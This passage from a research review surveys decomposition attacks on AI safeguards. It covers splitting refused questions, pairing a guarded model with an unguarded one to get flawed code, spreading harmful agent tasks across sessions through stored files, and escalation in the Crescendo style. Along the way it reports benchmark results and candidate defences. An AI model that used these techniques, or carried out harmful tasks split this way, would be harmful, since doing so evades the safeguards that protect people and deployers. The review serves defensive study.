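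Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of 0.60 on split questions, not much better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts from both groups, the AUC rose to 0.76 for split questions and 0.89 for jailbreaks. These conditions favoured the defender, because the same model had generated both the training and the test attacks.

A provider can tolerate few false alarms, which limits how many split questions a filter can catch. If the suspicion scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.76 would catch about 9% of split questions at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.89 would catch about 28%.

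The test is hard because both groups of prompts concern dangerous subjects, so the filter can't score well just by separating dangerous subjects from harmless ones. Its AUC would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, but the hard comparison is the relevant one for honest users who work on these subjects.

Much of the difficulty comes from judging each question alone. Pramod and colleagues gave monitors all the sub-requests of a task together, and twelve of fourteen set-ups had an AUC above 0.90, though with different tasks and a newer model. Brown and colleagues' account-level defence, which judges a user's most suspicious prompts together, also did better than their single-prompt filter.

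### When another model decides what counts as success

Some studies report much higher success rates. Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, tested splitting on six models and succeeded on 77.5% to 95.4% of harmful requests, with rates above 90% for four of the models. When asked directly, the same models complied with 4% to 26% of requests. These results don't show that this attack is about twice as effective as the one that scored 50.6% against GPT-5.

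The test used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests with no answer key. Another model, Mixtral-8x7B, counted a final response as a success if it addressed the request in any way, even as fiction or an educational explanation. Only explicit refusals and completely unrelated responses counted as failures, so a vague or wrong answer scored the same as an accurate one. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and acknowledge that this is not a full validation.

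The attack also differs in structure because one model played all three roles, so the guarded model itself wrote the final response, with the original request in its context. In one published example, the sub-answers were ordinary advice about safety at public events, and the text became harmful only when the model combined them. The guarded model therefore produced a forbidden answer, as in a jailbreak, and a filter on that final response could have caught it.

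Srivastav and Zhang had no weak model to compare against, and their targets were mostly small models that an attacker could run without a provider. Brown and colleagues found that, with a simple jailbreak, most of the weak models they tried scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a similar set of requests. An attack could therefore succeed on more than 90% of such requests and still provide no uplift.

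More recent evidence also relies on judge models. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues used a model without refusal training to split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and later to combine each set of answers. They put the questions to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which refused 1.8% of them outright and 19.2% in part, and answered the rest. GPT-5 had refused a far larger share in the 2025 study, but the two sets of questions differ too much for the comparison to show a change in OpenAI's safeguards.

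Four judge models then compared pairs of combined answers to the same goal and chose the one that would be more useful in practice. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models often won. DeepSeek's model did comparatively badly, which Liao and colleagues connect to its high outright refusal rate of 11.1%. Partial refusals seem to protect less, because the fragments a model still provides can be useful in combination. The study did not check whether the winning answers were correct or measure what the unguarded model could have written alone.

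Liao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect more risk from larger models. Let *R* be the probability that the combined answers amount to something forbidden, and *R\** the same probability if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned everything its training data implied. For *k* questions,

|*R* − *R\**| ≤ √(½ × (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ))

where each Δ measures, in nats, how far the real model's answers to one question diverge from the ideal model's. Larger models usually predict text better, so Δ shrinks and *R* has to come closer to *R\**. If the training data contains the pieces of something dangerous, a better model should be better at supplying them.

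The bound applies in both directions, however, so in principle a larger model could be less risky. The bound is also very loose for answers of realistic length. Suppose the model diverges from the ideal by 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word) and each of five answers has 300 tokens. Each Δ is then 3, and the right-hand side is √7.5, or about 2.7. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information in this case. The evidence that larger models help attackers more comes from the judges' preferences, not from the theorem.

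### From test answers to real harm

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied human novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

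The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference was not significant either. The AI group also got further through the steps of most procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

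The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants did not have to split their questions, because the researchers used models without safety classifiers. They therefore probably had at least as much help available as an attacker could get from the same models by decomposition. Even so, few of them finished. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Multiple-choice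 scores do not measure any of these difficulties.

The result doesn't transfer easily to today's models or to more capable attackers. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, steps that would make real misuse harder.

AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that across eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so attackers may not need to split many of their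 questions. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which fits the suggestion that users partly limit performance.

The two studies are consistent if the models mainly contribute knowledge and reasoning, and laboratory work also requires other things. Computer attacks require no laboratory, so the lack of a clear effect in the laboratory is little reassurance about them. Brown and colleagues measured a modest uplift on cyber questions, but they used only 15.

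## Using a capable guarded model together with a weaker unguarded one

In the question-splitting experiments, the attacker's weak model planned the questions and assembled the answers. An attacker can also give the weak model the openly harmful part of the job. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied this arrangement in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a version of which appeared at ICML in 2025.

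Attackers can combine the two models because many harmful tasks have one part that is hard but harmless and another that is easy but harmful. A capable guarded model can do the hard part and has no reason to refuse it. A weaker model without effective safeguards can't do the hard part, but it can do the easy one and usually complies. For example, writing a reliable program takes much more skill than adding a security flaw to a finished one.

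### The threat model

The attacker has a set of models, *M*, and wants an output that passes some test *r*, such as "this is a working malicious program". At each step the attacker looks at the transcript so far, τ, and chooses the next prompt *x* and the model *m* that will receive it:

*a*(*M*, τ, *r*) = (*x*, *m*)

The attacker wins as soon as an output passes the test and loses after a fixed number of failed steps. If *M* contains only one model, this is ordinary single-model misuse. Having several models helps the attacker only if the models have different strengths. Jones and colleagues study models that differ in ability and willingness, but point out that models could also differ in tools or information.

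This threat model must assume a limited attacker, because someone who could produce the harmful output unaided could have any model copy it out, and every model would then count as misusable. Jones and colleagues argue that the limits are realistic when the models exceed human ability, or when the attacker wants to automate the work and has to fix one strategy in advance. Their experiments mostly concern automation, so they don't measure what a skilled person could do by hand with the same two models.

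### A test with deliberately flawed code

In the main experiment, the attacker wants a program that does its job but contains a particular security flaw. The attacker might add such a program to an open-source project and exploit the flaw later. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class, with three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. The guarded model (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) solved the programming question from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw. One of five weaker models then edited the flaw into the solution. GPT-4 graded the results and counted a success only if the program would run as written and contained the flaw.

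In the first of two controls, a single model had to write the flawed program in response to one request. In the second, a single model did both steps, to check whether splitting the task was enough without a second model. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column compares the combination with the more successful control.

| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus | Points added by Opus |
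|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 6.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero on both controls because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but couldn't write the programs. The two models together succeeded in 43% of cases. Mistral and Mixtral did worse when the task was split within one model, so splitting alone doesn't explain the gain.

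Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises as either model improves, and they expect the risk to grow, but the trend has exceptions. Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B, probably because it refused more often, and Mixtral was the best weaker model alone but third best when paired with a guarded model. Replacing Haiku, the smallest Claude model, with Opus raised success by four to eight points for the three best weaker models. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so any one of those differences could be mostly noise. Using the cheapest guarded model apparently gave an attacker most of the benefit.

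### How much weight the test can bear

One model wrote the questions and another graded the answers. Jones and colleagues accepted this because experts would otherwise have had to label 12,000 outputs, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. GPT-4 may also have scored polished code too highly, which would favour the combinations, since Claude wrote most of each program. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but they could easily explain the smaller differences in the table.

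A separate experiment combined DALL-E 3, an image generator that refuses to make explicit images, with an older open model that makes poor ones. The researchers labelled the images themselves instead of using a model as grader, in shuffled order and without knowing how each image was made. The combination succeeded on 14% to 54% of prompts, depending on the type of scene, while neither model alone exceeded 12% on any type.

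The gain from a second model was smaller in other tests. On 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% to 22% with help from Opus. In a simulation of manipulative political messages aimed at one reader, Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 47% to 68% when it split the task on its own, and to 72% with help from Opus.

Brown and colleagues object that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example hacking tasks in Jones and colleagues' paper, so an attacker with access to either model would not need a second one. They also note that the study does not compare its method with established jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues concede that stronger jailbreaks would probably have worked on some of their tasks. They argue that combining models would still work if jailbreaks became difficult or impossible, because the attacker never has to get past the guarded model's refusals.

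### No provider sees the whole task

In the code experiment, the guarded model contributed only a secure program that any customer might want. This case is harder than the one the leakage theory covers, because a secure program reveals little or nothing about the flaw that someone will add later. The attacker gets skilled work from the guarded model, and a cap on leaked information doesn't limit that.

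The provider's records don't help much either, because they contain only an ordinary programming request and a good answer to it. The harmful step happens on the weaker model. If that model also runs on a commercial service, the two providers could in principle compare records. But an attacker can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody else sees the harmful step.

Jones and colleagues want developers to test new models in combination with others, and to repeat the tests after release because each newly published model creates new combinations. They acknowledge that this leads to awkward decisions. A model whose only strength is summarising server logs might still help an attacker by preparing material for a weaker model, but the same ability helps people who defend servers. No provider could refuse all requests for such help and still have a useful product.

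### Counting only the added risk

A common reply is that a provider should answer only for the risk its model adds to what is already available, which is the idea behind the uplift formula. Jones and colleagues counter that this added risk can be large even when the model behaves perfectly. Their results support both sides, since Opus added 39 points for an attacker with Llama 2 70B but only six for one with Mixtral.

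The reply also depends on what counts as already available. With Llama 2 70B as the weaker model, the attacker succeeded in 39.0% of cases with Haiku, 39.3% with Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus. If the other two are on the market, removing Haiku or Sonnet changes nothing for the attacker, and removing Opus lowers their success rate by about three points. Each model looks nearly harmless by this test, but removing all three lowers the success rate to 3.3%. All three came from Anthropic, but the same would be true if they came from three competitors. Added risk is a reasonable standard for one company deciding about one model, but a government using it to assess the whole market can miss a large risk because no single model adds much of it.

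### How close open-weight models are in 2026

The attacker starts with the best model they can use without effective safeguards, usually an open-weight model. Refusal training in these models is a weak barrier. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people have already fine-tuned many of them to do harmful tasks or switch off their safeguards.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch. AI companies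 may have had better private models earlier, as Raschka notes, but attackers can't normally use those.

Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are mostly similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete, with the best closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the true lag may be longer than the lag measured on public tests.

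A model may be further behind, or less far behind, in a dangerous skill than in general ability. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind overall when Moonshot released it in July 2026. The British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it much further behind at hacking. It scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76% for the top American models. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting the attacks. An attacker in July could therefore choose between a weaker model that would help and much stronger ones that were supposed to refuse, which is the situation Jones and colleagues describe.

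That gap may have narrowed quickly. In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

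So the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The cuts probably affect attackers even less, because attackers can instead use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The 81% also applies to the model as Moonshot released it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessments of open-weight models have to consider what they can do after malicious fine-tuning.

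### What a stronger baseline does to the guarded model's share

As the unguarded model improves, the attacker does better alone and gains less from adding the guarded model. In the biology test by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 gave no uplift to an attacker with Qwen3-235B, but that attacker still scored higher than one who combined the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5. A fall in uplift can therefore mean that safeguards have improved, or that the unguarded model has become capable enough that attackers no longer need the guarded one.

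For any particular harmful task, a guarded model probably provides uplift only temporarily. Uplift is highest while the best guarded models can help with the task and open-weight models can't. With open-weight models three to six months behind, this period lasts about that long. Once they catch up, uplift falls towards zero because the attacker no longer needs the guarded model. By then, the best guarded models can help with harder tasks, so uplift continues on those.

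In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. An attacker apparently doesn't need a guarded model for this work, though splitting the work with one might make it faster.

Combining two models can give an attacker some uplift even when the models are equally good. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose own computer produces one token per second while the provider's produces a hundred. This difference in speed matters for models like K3.1 Pro, which has around three trillion parameters and needs far more hardware than most people own. One model may also know more while the other reasons more reliably over a long task. Refusals inflate some measured uplift, however. Kimi K2 gained 33 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro's help in the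 same biology test, but like Llama 3.1 405B it had refused some questions when asked alone, and an attacker who removed those refusals would gain less.

There is also evidence that better guarded models make open ones more dangerous. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a guarded model's harmless answers and then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They report how much of the distance to a strong model the training closed:

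gap recovered = (trained − untrained) / (strong − untrained)

After training on a guarded model's answers, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% of the gap to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. With answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71% of the gap. Training on the open models' own answers or on chemistry textbooks gave little or no benefit, so the guarded model provided something the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. Safeguards did reduce the benefit. In a comparison using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, training on harmful answers closed 51% of the gap, while training on harmless ones closed 34%.

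These percentages are based on another model's scores and don't measure success in a laboratory. The scoring method agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs of answers they compared, but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted, and a single mistake can ruin a chemistry procedure.

Even so, the result complicates measuring uplift. After training, the attacker no longer needs the guarded model, and its provider sees nothing when the harm occurs. If someone then used the improved open model as the baseline, the guarded model would seem to add less than before, because the baseline already includes some of its help.

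## Splitting harmful tasks among the actions of AI agents

When an attacker splits a question, someone still has to combine the answers. Splitting a task for an agent can reduce this work, because the agent's files, database edits and messages remain after its session ends. Another session can continue from them, even though the model has no memory of the earlier one.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an office example in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*. An agent drafts some text and saves it in a shared file. Days later, another agent emails the file to a list of contacts as part of a routine job. Each step is ordinary, but together they may send out text that should have stayed inside the company. The second agent can read the file, but it usually has no record of who asked for it or why.

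Some agents also carry instructions from one session to the next by design. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes agent software that adds a memory file to the start of every new session. The agent can edit this file, so anything it writes there becomes a standing instruction. The software also wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a saved task list, so the agent may act on old notes while the user is away. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models. Outside text rarely led an agent to overwrite its trusted files, but harmful text already in those files could influence the agent and persist across sessions.

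### Tasks designed to be split

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a test of how often agents complete harmful tasks that an attacker has split up. Its 253 tasks take place in a simulated company with databases, file storage, a code repository and a chat system, and about a tenth also involve simulated colleagues. The tasks cover eight categories: data theft, destruction of systems, tampering with audit records, harassment, unauthorised access, financial crime, attacks through software code, and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access).

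The researchers started with a list of 335 basic actions that the company's software allows, such as querying a database or posting a message. They wrote 101 harmful goals by hand and drew a graph of how the steps toward each goal depend on one another. A program filled in the steps with actions from the list, and a model rejected combinations that no real attacker would plausibly use. GPT-4o turned each remaining graph into a task description that gives the goal but not the steps, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

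Every task had to be harmful as a whole, require several dependent steps that each looked harmless alone, and be too hard for a weak model without safeguards to complete. Brown and colleagues set similar conditions for their biology questions.

GPT-4o wrote a separate sequence of requests for each task instead of taking them from the graphs, because a step that was neutral in the abstract often looked harmful once it named a particular record to change. The sequences had three to nine requests, with an average of six. These steps are harmless in a narrower sense than the hints in the quiz, because each request looks harmless but the action that follows may not be. A monitor that reads the agent's actions could therefore have more evidence than one that reads only the user's requests.

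Each agent tried every task in a whole version, which gave it the full harmful task as one request, and a split version, which gave it the smaller requests one at a time. In the split version, the researchers cleared the conversation history after each request to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts, so only the state of the company's systems connected one step to the next.

To score a task, the researchers checked the company's systems for specific changes, such as a new row in a database. About three-quarters of these checks used fixed rules, and GPT-4o judged the rest, sometimes after a program had extracted the relevant file. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. The last column covers the split tasks that the agent neither completed nor explicitly refused.

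| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Failed by error, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 26.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
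| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 66.1 |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. They often did part of the work even when they did not finish, and they passed 62% to 87% of the individual checks on split tasks. Partial completion can still cause harm, such as the theft of most of a customer database.

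Splitting had a different effect on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model. The model refused few whole tasks, so splitting could do little to reduce refusals, yet it doubled the completion rate. Among the tasks the model did not refuse, it completed about 21% of the whole ones and 33% of the split ones. Splitting probably helps a weak agent by giving it a plan. By contrast, Brown and colleagues found that splitting lowered the score on questions a model was willing to answer.

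### Checking the steps and the tasks

Three guard models that were not used to build the test classified each of the 1,522 requests on its own. On average, they labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the requests harmless. One person labelled a random sample of 150 requests and agreed with each guard model on at least 94% of them.

The remaining 3% could matter more than it seems, because a task has about six chances to set off a filter. Each guard model flagged roughly 41 to 53 requests. Blocking those requests would have interrupted at most 16% to 21% of the tasks, a limit reached only if every flagged request belonged to a different task, so most of the attacks would still have gotten through.

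To check that the whole tasks were hard, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The model refused none of the tasks but also completed none, passing 5.9% of the individual checks. An attacker with only this model would therefore need help to complete the tasks, even though it did not refuse them.

But a real attacker could start with a much better model. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, and it completed more of the split tasks than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It failed on the whole tasks because it refused nearly 90% of them. An attacker who removed those refusals might not need to split the tasks or use a guarded model. The study did not test this, so its completion rates are weak evidence of misuse uplift.

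The attacker in DecompBench already has an agent working inside the company's systems, so they are more like a dishonest employee than an outsider. Some dishonest employees could change a record or copy a file by hand, and how much time or skill the agent saves them is a separate question.

### Why execution errors offer little reassurance

Explicit refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of an agent's failures on split tasks. The rest were execution errors. For four of the seven agents, the most common cause was misusing a service, for example by sending a malformed command. Other agents looked for a database table and never found it, or misread a value that an earlier step had saved. In one case the agent understood what to write into a database but kept getting a column name or value format wrong until it ran out of steps. No single cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's errors.

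In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures, the first mistake occurred in the last third of the sequence, when the agent had already done much of the work.

A model that recognises a harmful request may well refuse it again, but one that fails because it mistyped a column name may succeed when the attacker retries. Developers also have good reason to fix such mistakes, because they spoil honest work in the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the research group METR, reports fast progress on tasks relevant to AI research. If agents become more reliable in general, they should complete more of these split tasks, even if their safeguards stay the same.

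DecompBench doesn't show this trend. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models refused more often, which explains about 11 points of the 20-point gap between the OpenAI models and 8 of the 25 between the Anthropic models. The rest came from errors. After reading the records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues blamed the errors on "overthinking", which a later version might not do.

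Another possible explanation is that some agents notice something wrong and put less effort into the task. The scoring counts only explicit refusals as safety behaviour, so it would record these cases as errors. If they were common, the larger models would be somewhat safer than their refusal rates suggest. The published results can't distinguish between the two explanations, and a provider could not rely on such behaviour without knowing when it occurs.

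The completion rates on split tasks are reasonably stable. They varied by two to four points across three runs of each of the three smaller models, though the four larger models were run only once. With 253 tasks, each score has a chance error of about three points, so the gap between GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 5 is much too large to be noise, but the gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 could be.

The setting limits the results more, because the company is simulated, all the tasks are in English, and nearly half involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. A real company might restrict what an agent can access, or have an accountant who notices a changed invoice. Kothamasu and colleagues did not measure account enforcement, the safeguard most likely to connect the steps. They argue that the threat is realistic partly because attackers divided up a cyberattack in a similar way in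 a 2025 espionage campaign.

### Tasks that someone split afterwards

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test, MT-AgentRisk, built from 365 harmful tasks, nearly all from other safety tests. In these tasks, an agent uses a web browser, a file system, a database, a command line or the note-taking program Notion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a series of two to seven messages.

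Spreading harmful tasks out instead of requesting them all at once raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, 27 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the smallest, 9 points. DeepSeek's small increase doesn't show that it is safe, because it completed 89% of the tasks in their spread-out form and so must have completed about 80% when asked all at once, which left little room for an increase.

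General ability did not predict the results well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked next to each other on an index of general ability, but GPT-5.2 completed 51% of the spread-out tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 79%. Li and colleagues think OpenAI's investment in safety training probably explains the difference, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training. The paper also proposes a defence, ToolShield, in which agents learn from trial runs of a new tool.

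About 30% of the rewritten tasks in MT-AgentRisk split the harmful goal into parts, while the others kept it whole and made it harder to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both kinds at similar rates, 69% for the split tasks and 73% for the others.

As in DecompBench, most of the agents' failures were not hidden refusals. Of the six models' 302 runs that ended in neither completion nor refusal, 74% failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 classified which runs were complete. Human reviewers agreed with about 94% of the 309 completions they checked, but they did not check runs that GPT-4.1 had marked as failures.

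Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk to compare it with DecompBench. GPT-5-mini refused 46% of the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk and 24% of the spread-out ones, compared with 88% and 6% in DecompBench. Its completion rate rose from 33% to 49% in MT-AgentRisk and from zero to 68% in DecompBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. DecompBench's whole tasks are evidently easier to recognise as harmful and harder to complete, while its steps are less recognisable as harmful. Kothamasu and colleagues think the steps may look so harmless because the tasks were designed to be split from the start.

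An agent's score may depend partly on how well someone split the task, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the splitting was clumsy. Li and colleagues had four security experts split 100 tasks by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 93% of them, up from 39% when asked directly. With automatic rewriting, it completed 72% of the full set but 88% of a random sample of 100. That 16-point difference is surprisingly large for a random sample, so the experts' lead is weak evidence that they split tasks better than automatic rewriting did.

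### What happens when the agent remembers

DecompBench clears the history between steps, so its agents might have refused more often if they could have seen the earlier requests. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this idea on agents that write software. It contains 199 sets of three tickets, the short work requests that software teams use. Each ticket asks for an ordinary change, but the three changes together create a security flaw in the application. The attacker writes the tickets and never states a harmful goal to the agent.

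After the agent finished, a program attacked the application to check whether the flaw was there. This is firmer evidence than another model's opinion, and when the researchers repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand, all of them worked. Nine agents from six companies introduced the flaw in 53% to 86% of cases and refused only twice in total. When four of these agents received all three changes in a single request, they introduced it in 0% to 20.4% of cases. The Claude agents usually refused, while OpenAI's usually wrote a safe version.

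Steinberg and Gal then kept all three tickets in one session, so the agent could see the earlier requests. The success rate fell by 23 points for GPT-5.3, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for GPT-5.4, and it hardly changed for the Gemini and Kimi agents. The paper says this closed about half of the gap between separate tickets and a single request, but by its own figures, memory closed between 4% and 35% of the gap for the four agents tested both ways.

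Most of the problem therefore remained when the agent had all the evidence in its context window. If a provider restored memory across sessions, the model could connect the steps but might still fail to do so. AI code reviewers read the finished changes and also approved about a quarter of the flawed ones.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary tickets produce flaws, because the researchers started with about 400 candidates and kept those that reliably led to a flaw when someone carried them out as planned. The result is also more hopeful in one way than the leakage theory, because protection here need not make the agent less useful to honest customers. They don't want security flaws, so an agent that caught these would serve them better.

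### Harm that builds up through stored files

Lin and colleagues studied attacks on safeguards that see only the current request and the action the agent is about to take. The attacker spreads a forbidden goal over several sessions, and the agents save intermediate results in files, which the last session combines. The safeguard accepts every request because each one is unremarkable. A new session can begin when someone clears the conversation, starts a fresh copy of the agent or hands the work to an agent with a different role.

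The researchers compared this attack with five others on six models, using 53 tasks about private data. It had the highest success rate on five of the models, ranging from 20% on GPT-5 nano to 76% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Mistral Small 3.2, an older jailbreak succeeded more often, at 53% compared with 37%.

The headline improvement of "up to 28.14 percentage points" over the best existing attacks is measured against Crescendo on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although another attack did better than Crescendo on that model. Against the strongest competitor, the improvement is 18 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1 and 13 points on the other four models where the method performed best.

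The tasks are also milder than the word "attack" suggests. Some are ordinary questions about a user's own spending, apparently prohibited only because the experiment's rules forbade the agents to reveal exact data. The results are stronger evidence that attackers can use stored files to get around a rule than that doing so leads to serious harm. A monitor that read the requests from every session together still missed more than half of the successful attacks.

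Lin and colleagues suggest recording which session wrote each file, the request behind it and the agent's role. A monitor could check this record when another agent opened the file, and flag actions that combined files with mismatched origins. The researchers have not built such a system. Companies routinely share files between projects, so it could raise many false alarms, but nobody has measured how many.

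Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, built a defence along these lines, though for a different threat. The user is innocent, and the attacker has tampered with add-on packages that the agent uses. One package plants something in a file, and another acts on it in a later session. Across 270 cases and seven models, the attacks succeeded 47% to 77% of the time. In 53% of the runs, the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's.

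One defence tells the agent where each file it opens came from. Before the agent acts, a separate reviewer compares the planned action with the user's request and gives advice, but the agent makes the final decision. In tests with three agent set-ups, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9% and raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 79.6% to 87.5%. It used 4.3% of the total tokens.

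The reviewer compares each action with the user's request, which is a reliable guide to what the agent should do when the user is innocent. In a decomposition attack, the user is the attacker and has asked for every step, so this comparison would find nothing wrong. The record of where files came from could still help, but the reviewer would have to infer the user's goal from it.

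## Leading a conversation step by step toward a refused request

Escalation attacks, unlike decomposition attacks, work only if the model can see its earlier answers. The best-known example is Crescendo, which three Microsoft researchers described in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a conversation that opens with a harmless general question related to the forbidden goal. Each later message refers to the model's last answer and asks for something a little closer to that goal. The attacker never has to state the goal or write anything harmful, because the model supplies the harmful material.

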